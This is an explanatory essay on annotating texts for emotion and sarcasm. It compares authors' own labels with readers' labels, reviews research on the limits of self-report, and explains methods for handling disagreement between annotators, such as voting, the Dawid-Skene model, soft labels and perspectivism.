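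Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021), in *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, found that readers recovered writers' emotions less well than a model did. They used posts from Vent, a social network where people tag each post with their own emotion. The model learned from millions of these tags, which covered 88 emotions. On 2,640 further posts, the readers' F1 against the writers' tags was 0.15, and the model's was 0.18. The model predicted the readers' labels better, with an F1 of 0.25, although it had not learned from any reader.

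One likely reason is that a model trained on text by millions of writers learns what people usually feel when they write certain words. Readers guess in much the same way, and neither method can detect what was unusual about a particular writer. But part of the difference may come from the scoring, because each post had one tag from its writer and labels from five readers, who often disagreed. The model's predictions therefore had more chances to match a reader's label.

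Yeo and Jaidka found that authors' labels can be easier for a model to learn than readers' labels. For pleasantness, a model trained and tested on writers' own ratings had an F1 of 0.74, while the best model for readers' ratings had 0.58. Writers' ratings were also easier to predict for most of the other qualities compared. Models that used writers' ratings correctly predicted whether writers would recommend their purchase 72 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 64 percent for models that used readers' ratings. These writers had answered detailed questions about their purchase, so their texts probably contained much more useful information for a model than a short post does.

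Labels that follow regularly from the words are easy to predict, but whether they are valid depends on what the project wants to measure. If annotators marked "joy" wherever they saw an exclamation mark, a model could predict their labels without error, but the labels would be a poor measure of joy. In the monologues, a model given the recordings scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of activation and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Anyone who used the observers' ratings, because they were more predictable, to find out how agitated the speakers felt would have learned almost nothing about it. Being unpredictable doesn't make labels valid either, since an author who clicks at random also produces labels that no model can predict.

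For some purposes, the outside label is the valid one. Kajiwara and colleagues note that a dialogue system needs to predict how its messages will make a user feel, and the user is a reader. The review of empathy detection includes a dataset in which people playing managers emailed their staff about a lost customer, then rewrote the email to show more empathy. Outsiders scored both versions, which makes sense if the aim is to help managers write emails that come across as caring. In other datasets in the review, people wrote essays about distressing news stories and rated how much sympathy they felt. An outsider's score for one of those essays would measure how sympathetic the writer sounded, not how much sympathy the writer felt, even if a model could easily learn to predict that score.

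## When are authors wrong or untruthful about their own texts?

Suppose someone comments "Some of us have to work!" under a friend's holiday photos. They later label the comment as friendly teasing, although they wrote it out of envy. The label could be false for any of these reasons:

- The author never realized they were envious.
- They knew at the time, but now remember being in a good mood.
- The form offered only "friendly" and "hostile", and "friendly" seemed closer.
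- They remember the envy and would rather not admit it.

The remedy for a wrong or untruthful report depends on its cause. Asking sooner helps authors who would otherwise forget, but not those who never noticed, for example, the envy behind a comment they wrote. Anonymity may make a liar more honest, but it doesn't improve anyone's memory. Authors can also describe their own state of mind correctly and still be wrong about how a comment comes across to readers.

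### Knowing a feeling without knowing its cause

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against self-reports. In one experiment, 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked directly whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

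Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their judgments by naming a plausible cause, based on ideas about causes that most people around them share, rather than by observing their own thinking. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is also an obvious one, as when someone dislikes a stranger for hitting him.

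This is a serious problem for a dataset that records why people wrote something, but a less serious one for a dataset that records what they felt or meant. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than any observer about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, and may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. The person who commented on the photos might blame the friend's boasting when the real cause was a bad night's sleep, and still be right that they felt envy.

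Some of the evidence that Nisbett and Wilson review does concern feelings. In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when a slide showed a snake. Afterward, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than did people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats, but they did not report being less afraid. Perhaps their fear had lessened without their noticing. Or they may have been just as afraid and approached the snake anyway, in which case their reports were correct.

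Critics have questioned what the stockings experiment shows. Nisbett and Wilson themselves admit that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the data cannot withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to give the answers they think an experimenter wants. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its causes. People might be able to observe how they decide but not what made them decide one way rather than another.

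Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report information they were paying attention to, and that inaccurate reports come from asking about things they never paid attention to, which forces them to guess. By this reasoning, an author who deliberately chose a sarcastic phrase should be able to say so. But an author who never considered whether they were slightly or moderately annoyed may invent an answer when asked to rate their annoyance on a form.

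More recent evidence suggests that people can explain some of their choices well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or two movies. The options differed on nine features, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies.

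Other people then saw all the choices that one participant had made and tried to infer the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their guesses had an average correlation with the weights of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. The original participants therefore seem to have known something about their choices that they could not have inferred from the choices alone.

The experiment made this sort of self-knowledge easier than usual, because the features were in plain view and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. A project therefore can't find reliable authors by asking people how well they know themselves.

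### What friends judge better

Whether people are the best judges of themselves also depends on what they are judging. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts that people are better than others at judging their own inner states, such as anxiety, because others can't observe those states directly. It predicts that others are better at judging very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves objectively. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire adds that people who know us well should also be better than we are at judging our outward behavior.

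To test the model, Vazire asked 165 people to rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them too. She also needed a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), participants took an IQ test and joined a leaderless group discussion, which showed who took charge. They also gave a stern experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders watched the videos for nervous hand and mouth movements.

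| Traits | Who should be more accurate | Who was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, self-esteem | The person | The person |
| Talkativeness, assertiveness | Friends | Neither |
| Intelligence, creativity | Friends | Friends |

The anxiety result is impressive because the test used outward signs of nervousness, which might have favored observers. The result for talkativeness and assertiveness does not support the prediction in Vazire's essay, although the essay calls the findings consistent with the model. Other evidence on behavior is mixed. In an earlier study by Vazire and Matthias Mehl, people wore a device that sampled the sounds of their daily lives for four days. They and those close to them were about equally accurate overall, but people knew better how often they argued, and others knew better how often they attended class. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes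 a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted people's behavior better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison.

Vanity doesn't fully explain why people misjudge their own intelligence or looks. Friends and family rated participants even more flatteringly than participants rated themselves, but the people they rated highest tended to score highest. Vazire writes for the Association for Psychological Science that self-ratings were "all over the place", with some people overestimating themselves and others underestimating themselves.

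Later research on abilities found that other people do not always judge a desirable trait better than the person being judged. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 233 people aged 14 and 215 aged 18. Participants and their peers both judged numerical intelligence and creativity with some accuracy, but only peers could judge the 14-year-olds' verbal intelligence. *Believing in one's abilities*, which reviews this and related studies, reports that people mostly knew more than others about their own ability to understand themselves and deal with other people.

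All these studies concern lasting traits, while an author label usually concerns one moment. *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (Sun and Vazire, 2019) comes closer to the second case. For a week, 248 people wore an audio recorder and reported four times a day how they were behaving and feeling. Observers then rated the recordings. People could tell when they were being more or less outgoing, but there was less evidence that they could tell how considerate they were being. If the same is true of writing, authors are a good source on whether they felt anxious when they wrote a message, but a worse one on whether the message was kind.

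### Misjudging how a message will read

Authors can know exactly what they meant and still overestimate how clearly they expressed it. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) had students send a partner sarcastic and serious statements about everyday topics and predict how often the partner would tell which was which. The senders expected their partners to be right about 78 percent of the time, whether by e-mail or by voice. Partners who heard the statements were right 73 percent of the time, but those who read them in an e-mail were right 56 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

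The senders' prediction was nearly correct for voice, so general overconfidence doesn't explain their much larger error for e-mail. Senders seem to have overlooked what is lost when the reader can't hear the tone. Kruger and colleagues suggest that people "hear" the intended tone as they write and have trouble imagining the message without it.

They tested this explanation in two further experiments. In one, senders read their statements aloud before e-mailing them, either in a tone that fit what they meant or in the opposite tone, such as reading a sarcastic statement as if it were serious. Senders who used the opposite tone were less overconfident, presumably because it made them notice that the words could be taken another way. In the other experiment, people e-mailed jokes to someone. Those who had first watched a performance of the jokes expected the recipient to find them funnier, although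 the recipient would see only the text.

The partners had no surrounding conversation, so people may do better than 56 percent with real e-mails. Still, the results suggest that a project can ask authors whether they meant to be sarcastic, since the senders knew their own intentions. Readers are a better source on whether a message is clearly sarcastic, because that depends on how others will understand it.

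The findings are also relevant to posts that give no visible clue to their irony. Such a post can still satisfy Grice's definition of speaker meaning if its author could hear the irony and assumed that readers would recognize it, even if every reader takes it literally.

Overconfidence may also affect which posts authors tag as sarcastic. If they add tags only when they expect to be misunderstood, and expect this too rarely, readers will misunderstand many of the remarks that authors leave untagged.

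### Late answers and leading questions

Many author labels come from people looking back at old posts, which were up to a year old in Li and colleagues' study. People can misremember what they used to think, as in an experiment by Bem and McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Participants wrote essays arguing against their own opinions, and those who felt they had chosen freely moved toward the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. People in a comparison group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

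A week's delay alone did not harm anyone's memory. People misremembered their earlier views when they had changed their minds without noticing. Authors may therefore be least reliable about old posts on subjects they now see differently, such as a former partner or a politician who has since disappointed them. Bem and McConnell's participants changed their minds through writing, so an author may misremember their earlier beliefs even right after finishing an argumentative post.

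An author who has forgotten what they meant can still reread the post and judge it from the words, much as an outside annotator would, but the result looks like an author label. Ericsson and Simon warn of a similar problem when researchers ask people to describe their thinking in general instead of on a particular occasion. Someone asked whether they usually joke in their comments has to generalize from whatever examples come to mind, which may not be typical.

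The wording of a question can affect how people explain their own answers, even when the memory is fresh. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when the researchers asked why they had given an answer, but about a third said yes when asked directly whether the pairs had influenced them.

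When asked directly, far more students reported an influence on some of the expected answers than could have been affected, and nobody reported an influence on others. The direct question therefore did more than help students notice a real influence. Similarly, if a form asks an author whether a post was "partly motivated by envy", the author may say yes because the suggestion sounds plausible.

Answer options can also influence people by suggesting what is normal. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. Some saw a scale with several options below two and a half hours and only one above, and 16 percent of them reported watching more than two and a half hours. Others saw a scale that began at "up to two and a half hours" and had several higher options, and 38 percent of them reported watching more than that. People apparently took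 the middle of the scale as typical and placed themselves accordingly. A rating scale for anger could have the same effect if most of its options described strong anger.

One remedy is to ask authors for details. Ericsson and Simon give the example of someone who has just solved a problem. If a researcher asks whether they used intermediate goals, a yes is weak evidence, because they could say yes without remembering. If they immediately describe a particular goal that fits how they solved the problem, they probably remember it. This supports Oprea and Magdy's decision to have people explain what made their tweets sarcastic. Authors can still invent an explanation, but it gives researchers something to check.

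### "Only joking"

People sometimes write ambiguously so that they can later deny what they meant. Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee explain why in *The Logic of Indirect Speech* (2008). They imagine a driver whom a police officer has stopped, and who would like to offer a bribe but does not know whether the officer is honest. The driver can say nothing, offer money openly, or ask whether there is "some way" to settle the matter on the spot:

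| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | Driver gets a ticket | Driver gets a ticket |
| Offer a bribe openly | Driver pays the bribe and leaves | Driver is under arrest |
| Hint at a bribe | Driver pays the bribe and leaves | Driver gets a ticket |

A hinted bribe works if a corrupt officer understands it and an honest one can't be sure enough to make an arrest. The speaker then does as well as if they had made an open offer to the corrupt officer or said nothing to the honest one. This is plausible deniability, in which a speaker conveys something but keeps an innocent explanation available.

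Pinker and colleagues extend the idea to situations where the only penalty is embarrassment. A person who invites a friend upstairs "to see my etchings" may be making a sexual advance that both understand. If the friend declines, they can both act as though nobody made an advance, because neither can be certain how much the other understood. A denial can therefore be useful even if nobody believes it.

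When people object to a remark online, its writer may say "I was only joking." Sometimes this is true, and sometimes the writer meant the remark seriously and invented the joke afterward. The writer may also have made the remark ambiguous on purpose, hoping that sympathetic readers would take it seriously and everyone else would accept it as a joke. A dataset whose only labels are "joke" and "serious" has no correct label for such a remark. Even a true claim to have been joking shows only what the writer meant, and the remark may still be offensive.

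An author's statement about what they meant is weak evidence if they would have said the same thing had they meant the opposite. Paul Chambers said in court that his tweet about an airport was a joke. Almost any defendant who had really meant to threaten the airport would have said the same, so his testimony was weak evidence even if it was true. If a researcher had asked him in an anonymous survey before anyone complained, he would have had little reason to lie, and the same answer would have been much stronger evidence.

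People also have a reason to lie when a platform asks them to explain comments that its moderators have flagged. If answering "joke" prevents a suspension, many people will choose it, including some who would have answered honestly before the comment was flagged. These answers are therefore poor training data for a program that recognizes humor, unless the project can estimate how often people lie and correct for it.

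Authors face no such penalty in research surveys, but they can have other incentives to answer inaccurately. A survey that pays only for sarcastic tweets gives people a reason to pass off a sincere one as sarcastic. Payment for each answer, as in Ma and colleagues' chatbot, rewards people for clicking quickly. Someone who wants to think well of themselves may call a cruel remark playful even when nobody will know who wrote it.

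### When to believe the author

An author label is most trustworthy when it concerns something the author was attending to while writing, such as whether a remark was a joke. The author should answer soon afterward, about one specific text, and be free to use their own words or reject all the options. No answer should bring a reward or a penalty.

Existing methods meet only some of these conditions. Ma and colleagues' pop-ups appeared promptly but limited users to set options. Oprea and Magdy's survey let people explain their tweets in their own words, but it covered only older tweets. A sarcasm tag doesn't depend on memory or on a researcher's question, but the author writes it for readers and may add it to a sincere insult to be able to deny meaning it.

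Some of the conditions also conflict. People who know that a question will follow every message may start to write with the question in mind, so collecting labels immediately can make the texts less natural. Requiring an explanation discourages careless answers, but it also pushes authors to give reasons, the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson found least reliable. A project can reduce this risk by asking authors what they wanted to convey, not what caused them to write the text.

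When an author has something to lose, an admission is more believable than a denial. For example, a person who admits that a comment was spiteful could easily have called it a joke.

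## What does disagreement between annotators show?

When researchers cannot ask the author, or doubt the author's answer, they usually ask several outside annotators instead. These annotators often disagree. The text may have one correct label that some of them missed, or readers may take the text differently, so that each label correctly records one reader's view. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) calls these the prescriptive and the descriptive view of labeling. Researchers should remove disagreement on the prescriptive view, but on the descriptive view this destroys part of what they set out to measure. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) avoids the word "disagreement" where several labels are plausible, because the word implies that the annotators cannot all be right.

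### One comment, five answers

Someone on Reddit wrote, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" The comment belongs to a collection of 58,000 that Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, had people label with 27 emotions or "neutral". They asked annotators which emotions the writer had expressed. Three people labeled each comment, and two more joined if no two of the three had chosen the same emotion. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, lists the five answers for this comment:

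- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

Several things could explain the spread, and they call for different remedies:

| Possible cause | How it might apply here | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Someone clicked "admiration" by mistake | Checking the annotators' work |
| Overlapping labels | Joy, excitement and relief all suit good news after a long wait | Merging or redefining labels |
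| Missing information | Annotators saw neither the thread nor the forum, so they did not know what was good | Showing the conversation |
| Differences between readers | One person hears delight and another hears impatience | Nothing, if both readings are reasonable |

A reader who commented on Kucharski's article heard two-thirds annoyance and one-third relief, but none of the five annotators had chosen annoyance. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that an agreement score does not show what caused a disagreement.

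### Voting

The simplest way to aggregate labels is by majority vote, but no emotion has a majority here. For their experiments, Demszky and colleagues used a looser rule and kept any label that at least two annotators had chosen. That leaves only "approval", which three of the five had not chosen. About 7 percent of the comments had no label under this rule. The researchers left these out of their experiments but published every annotator's answers.

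A model trained on the remaining labels reached an F1 score of 0.46. Kucharski compared individual annotators with the same consensus and found that the model predicted it better than 87 percent of them did. The model had learned from thousands of examples which labels tend to meet the two-vote rule, whereas the annotators had only tried to read each comment. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it identified emotions better than people, and nobody compared the model's or the annotators' labels with the writers' own reports.

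A project can hold a stricter vote, with at least 12 annotators per text, and keep a label only if a statistically significant majority chose it. The remaining labels are better supported, but the project discards every text on which readers are closely divided, so a program trained on the rest is trained without doubtful cases.

### Weighting annotators by their errors

Voting gives equal weight to a careful annotator and someone who clicks at random. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. Dawid and Skene developed it to reconcile patient histories that several doctors had taken.

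Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody can see. Each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true label. An annotator who sees sarcasm everywhere, for example, has a high probability of answering "sarcastic" to sincere texts. The error rates would be easy to calculate from the true labels, and the true labels would be easier to estimate from the error rates. Since both are unknown, the method alternates between them:

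1. Make a first guess about each text, for example from the share of annotators who chose each label.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate how common each label is and what errors each annotator makes.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each label for each text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through step 3 with invented numbers. Their example has two unnamed categories, which can stand for sarcastic and sincere. Suppose that 20 percent of texts are sarcastic, and that three annotators have labeled one text:

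| Annotator | Says "sarcastic" when the text is sarcastic | Says "sarcastic" when it is sincere | Answer for this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Sarcastic |
| B | 65% | 30% | Sarcastic |
| C | 90% | 20% | Sincere |

For each label, the method multiplies how common the label is by the probability that each annotator would have given their answer if that label were true:

sarcastic: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

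sincere: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

probability of sarcastic = 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11

The text is therefore probably sincere, even though two of the three annotators labeled it sarcastic. A and B often see sarcasm that isn't there, while C rarely misses it. The low share of sarcastic texts also makes sarcasm less likely here, but even if half of all texts were sarcastic, the probability that this one is would be only 0.34.

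An annotator who answers at random has no effect on the result. One who always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is as informative as one who is always right, if most of the others are honest. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowdworkers' judgments of which sense a word had in a sentence. It labeled most sentences with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdworkers' labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

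*SURF* (2020) explains that Dawid and Skene's method assumes annotators make errors independently of one another and of the particular text. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model ignores how difficult a text is. But difficult texts mislead many people in the same way. Passonneau and Carpenter report that in one project to mark names in texts, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement. The method would count such agreement as evidence that the annotators were right.

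The method also measures each annotator's reliability by comparing their answers with the pooled answer. Suppose most annotators take a group of friends' deadpan jokes literally, and one recognizes the sarcasm. The method will assign that annotator a high false-positive rate for sarcasm and give their answers less weight.

Researchers now also apply the method to labels from language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine two models' labels for programmers' comments, starting from 400 labels by people. Independence may be harder to defend here, because two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

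### Keeping the spread

A soft label keeps the distribution of annotators' answers instead of reducing it to one label. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives each annotator one vote and divides it equally among the labels they chose. On the September comment, approval, admiration and gratitude would receive 0.2 each, and excitement, joy, relief and desire 0.1 each. Approval, the only label kept under the two-vote rule, would tie with admiration and gratitude.

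A program trained on majority-vote labels scores best by predicting the winning label with certainty. Soft labels instead record the share of annotators who chose each label, so if three of five readers call a text sarcastic, the best prediction is a 60 percent chance of sarcasm. Sirotkina (2026) writes in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* that switching to soft labels takes one line of code in existing software, and that majority voting became standard because annotation platforms produced single labels.

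Soft labels from a few annotators are imprecise, however. If 60 percent of all readers would call a text sarcastic, exactly three of five randomly chosen readers will do so only 35 percent of the time. A soft label also doesn't show whether each reader was unsure or whether confident readers disagreed. In the 2023 work on explanations, annotators judged whether one statement followed from another and could choose more than one answer, but 83 percent of responses contained only one. This suggests that most of the variation came from disagreement between people rather than each person's uncertainty.

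### Perspectivism and its critics

Perspectivism is the view that projects should keep and use differing labels. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021, often cited as Cabitza and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Weak perspectivism collects many people's judgments but then reduces them to one label by voting, weighting or discussion. Strong perspectivism keeps all the labels while training and testing the program. Using the Dawid-Skene method is therefore weakly perspectivist, and training on soft labels is strongly perspectivist.

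According to Sirotkina, weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists, and strong perspectivism assumes that several valid answers coexist. This goes beyond the original definitions, which concern what a project does with its labels. Researchers can keep every label and still think that some are wrong.

Basile and colleagues argue that keeping each annotator's label preserves minority views and warns users about borderline cases. They extend the argument beyond emotions and opinions because specialists also disagree, citing a study in which agreement on grades for ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25. They accept that collecting many labels is expensive and that programs are harder to test without a single correct answer.

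Critics can object that perspectivism treats disagreements caused by carelessness or bad instructions as differences in point of view. If two annotators disagree because the guidelines never defined "offensive", a program trained to reproduce both answers learns the effects of that omission rather than a difference in perspective. Basile and colleagues concede that some of the variation comes from inattention and list separating error from subjectivity as an open problem.

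One response to disagreement is to ask annotators for their reasons. For VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of texts, four people judged whether one text followed from the other and explained their answers. They later assessed whether each explanation supported its label. If nobody, including the person who wrote it, finds an explanation convincing on second reading, the label was probably a mistake. Reasons can also show that a disagreement is smaller than it looks. MCML, a machine-learning research center in Munich, summarizes work by Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) in which some annotators chose different labels but gave very similar explanations. These annotators may understand the text the same way and differ only about where one label ends and the next begins.

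Another objection is that a model of every view does not choose between them. A moderator must remove a comment or leave it up, and a forecast that readers will split 60 to 40 does not settle which to do. Perspectivists can answer that the forecast leaves the decision for later and makes it explicit. A forum could decide to review any post that 30 percent of readers would find threatening, whereas a majority vote sets the threshold at half without anyone having chosen it. This is a good answer, but someone still has to set the threshold and decide which readers count, and the labels do not settle either question.

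### Annotators who disagree with themselves

The case for keeping every label is stronger if the labels reflect lasting differences between people. To test this, a project can ask the same people again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported such a check. They then had 16 people label 200 texts, 50 for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later:

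| Question about the text | Same answer as another annotator | Same answer as two weeks before |
|---|---|---|
| Is it offensive? | 68% | 74% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 64% | 69% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 59% | 73% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76% | 81% |
| All four tasks | 67% | 74% |

Overall, people contradicted their own earlier answers in 26 percent of cases and one another in 33 percent. If readers did not differ in any lasting way, the two rates would be equal. The gap between the columns is therefore a rough measure of stable differences, and it is only about 7 points. The gap was widest for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider more objective than judgments of offensiveness.

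Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary ones. Nearly half of the 30 people who began did not finish, and some who did may have been inattentive. Still, an earlier hate speech study that recruited from the same site also found that people repeated their own answers about 74 percent of the time. A person can be sure of one answer today and of another in two weeks, so the 83 percent of responses with a single answer are weaker evidence of settled opinions than they seem.

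Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to help explain disagreement between annotators by also measuring how often annotators contradicted themselves. A text on which people differ but stick to their answers would be subjective, and one on which they also contradict themselves would be ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled. To check this, two researchers read the texts and classified them as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and even the classifications they agreed on after discussion did not match the predicted pattern. The theory is therefore unconfirmed, and the researchers could not reliably recognize the cause of a disagreement by reading the text.

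Annotators can even come to agree with each other more than with their own earlier judgments. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. Their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. However, the researchers had picked many of these texts because the first scores were far apart. Large differences that arise partly by chance tend to shrink on a second try, so the annotators had not necessarily developed a shared view.

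Expertise does not guarantee consistency either. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and assigned each episode one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert had designed the scheme, but the labels from three attempts, made five weeks to ten months apart, agreed with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. The episode boundaries were much more stable, at 0.47 to 0.73. Three families of language models repeated their own labels more reliably, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, though with almost no time between attempts.

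### Predicting who will disagree

If disagreement were entirely random, knowing how someone labeled earlier texts would not help predict their next answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, which tested such predictions. Fifteen teams submitted programs for one or both of its two tasks, which were to predict the distribution of answers to a text and to predict each annotator's answer.

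The organizers scored the predicted distributions by their distance from the real ones. On a rating scale, the distance is the share of votes that would have to move, multiplied by how many points they would move. If half the annotators rate a reply 1 for sarcasm, a quarter rate it 2 and a quarter rate it 3, a program that predicts everyone will rate it 1 is off by 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75. For yes-or-no questions, the distance is the sum of the differences between the predicted and real shares. If a program predicts an 80–20 split and the real split is 60–40, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

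For individual answers, the score was the error rate or, on rating scales, the average error as a fraction of the scale. Lower numbers are better throughout. The baseline ignored the text and always predicted the most common distribution or answer:

| What annotators judged | Distribution: best program | Distribution: baseline | Individuals: best program | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
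| Sarcasm of a reply, from 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether a reply is ironic | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The irony data are the most like ordinary annotation. They cover 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, labeled by 506 annotators. The best program was wrong about individual answers 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for the baseline, and no other team's improvement was statistically significant. If these annotators changed their answers as often as those in Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, no program could have done much better.

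The results for the last two datasets look far better, but only four people labeled each one, and they also wrote explanations of their answers. The three programs that best predicted individual answers used these explanations. An explanation can reveal the label it was written to justify, so the scores do not show how well a program could predict someone's answer from the text alone.

The overall winner gave a language model examples of how each annotator had labeled other texts. These examples improved its predictions considerably, while the annotators' demographic details added almost nothing. Another team, however, found nationality and ethnicity useful. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, education and political leaning explained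 only a limited part of the differences between annotators. The paper's own experiments used people's other comments to predict how they would judge conflicts described on a Reddit forum. The best accuracy in one set of tests was 71 percent, although about 70 percent of all verdicts were "not at fault".

Since annotators' past answers helped with prediction, some disagreement must come from stable habits rather than chance. But a habit doesn't always reflect a different perspective, because someone who never uses the top of a scale is predictable even if they understand every text as others do. Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results provide little evidence about readers a program has never encountered.

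In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried a technique that works well in mathematics. One language model produced ten predictions with its reasoning, another graded each step of the reasoning, and the program kept the prediction with the best grades. On the training data, this was hardly better than taking a single prediction, while averaging the ten or taking a vote among them helped consistently. The ten often included much better predictions, but the grader could not identify them. Both models were small, and stronger ones may do better. However, it is also unclear what counts as a correct step when reasonable people reach different answers.

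### Can more readers recover what the author meant?

All of these methods rely on readers' judgments alone, so they can recover the intended meaning only if the readers collectively have enough information to infer it. Kucharski recalls the best-known success of pooled judgment, which Francis Galton described in 1907. Hundreds of people at a livestock competition guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was within a pound of the truth. The guessers could all see the ox, and their errors in opposite directions canceled out. Readers of a sarcastic text may all be missing the same fact, in which case their errors would tend to go in the same direction and pooling would not remove them.

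Suppose that 20 percent of texts carry no visible cue to what the author meant, and that every reader gets these wrong. On the other 80 percent, each reader is right 80 percent of the time, and readers make their mistakes independently. One reader's accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 percent. On texts with a cue, a majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

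That makes 0.80 × 0.896, or about 72 percent, of all texts. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

| Readers | Right on texts with a cue | Right on texts without one | Right on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 72% |
| 5 | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| 11 | 99% | 0% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Pooling annotators' labels removes independent errors, but it cannot supply information the annotators lack. More sophisticated methods also fail when every annotator chooses the same wrong label. The Dawid-Skene method would assign that label with great confidence, and a soft label would give it 100 percent of the vote.

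In this example, unanimity would be a poor guide to whether the readers are right. All five would agree on 46 percent of the texts and be wrong on 43 percent of those. When they split, the majority would be right 91 percent of the time.

Real readers do not always make the same mistakes. If they guessed between two labels when a text had no cue, half of their guesses would be right, the limit would rise to 90 percent, and disagreement would be a useful sign that a label might be wrong. In the chatbot data from Ma and colleagues, unanimous outsiders did match the author more often than divided ones. But the studies of sarcasm and emotion suggest that readers share many of their errors. A majority of outsiders still missed much of the sarcasm, and in Bagdon and colleagues' study, a majority vote matched the authors' emotion labels hardly better than a single reader did.

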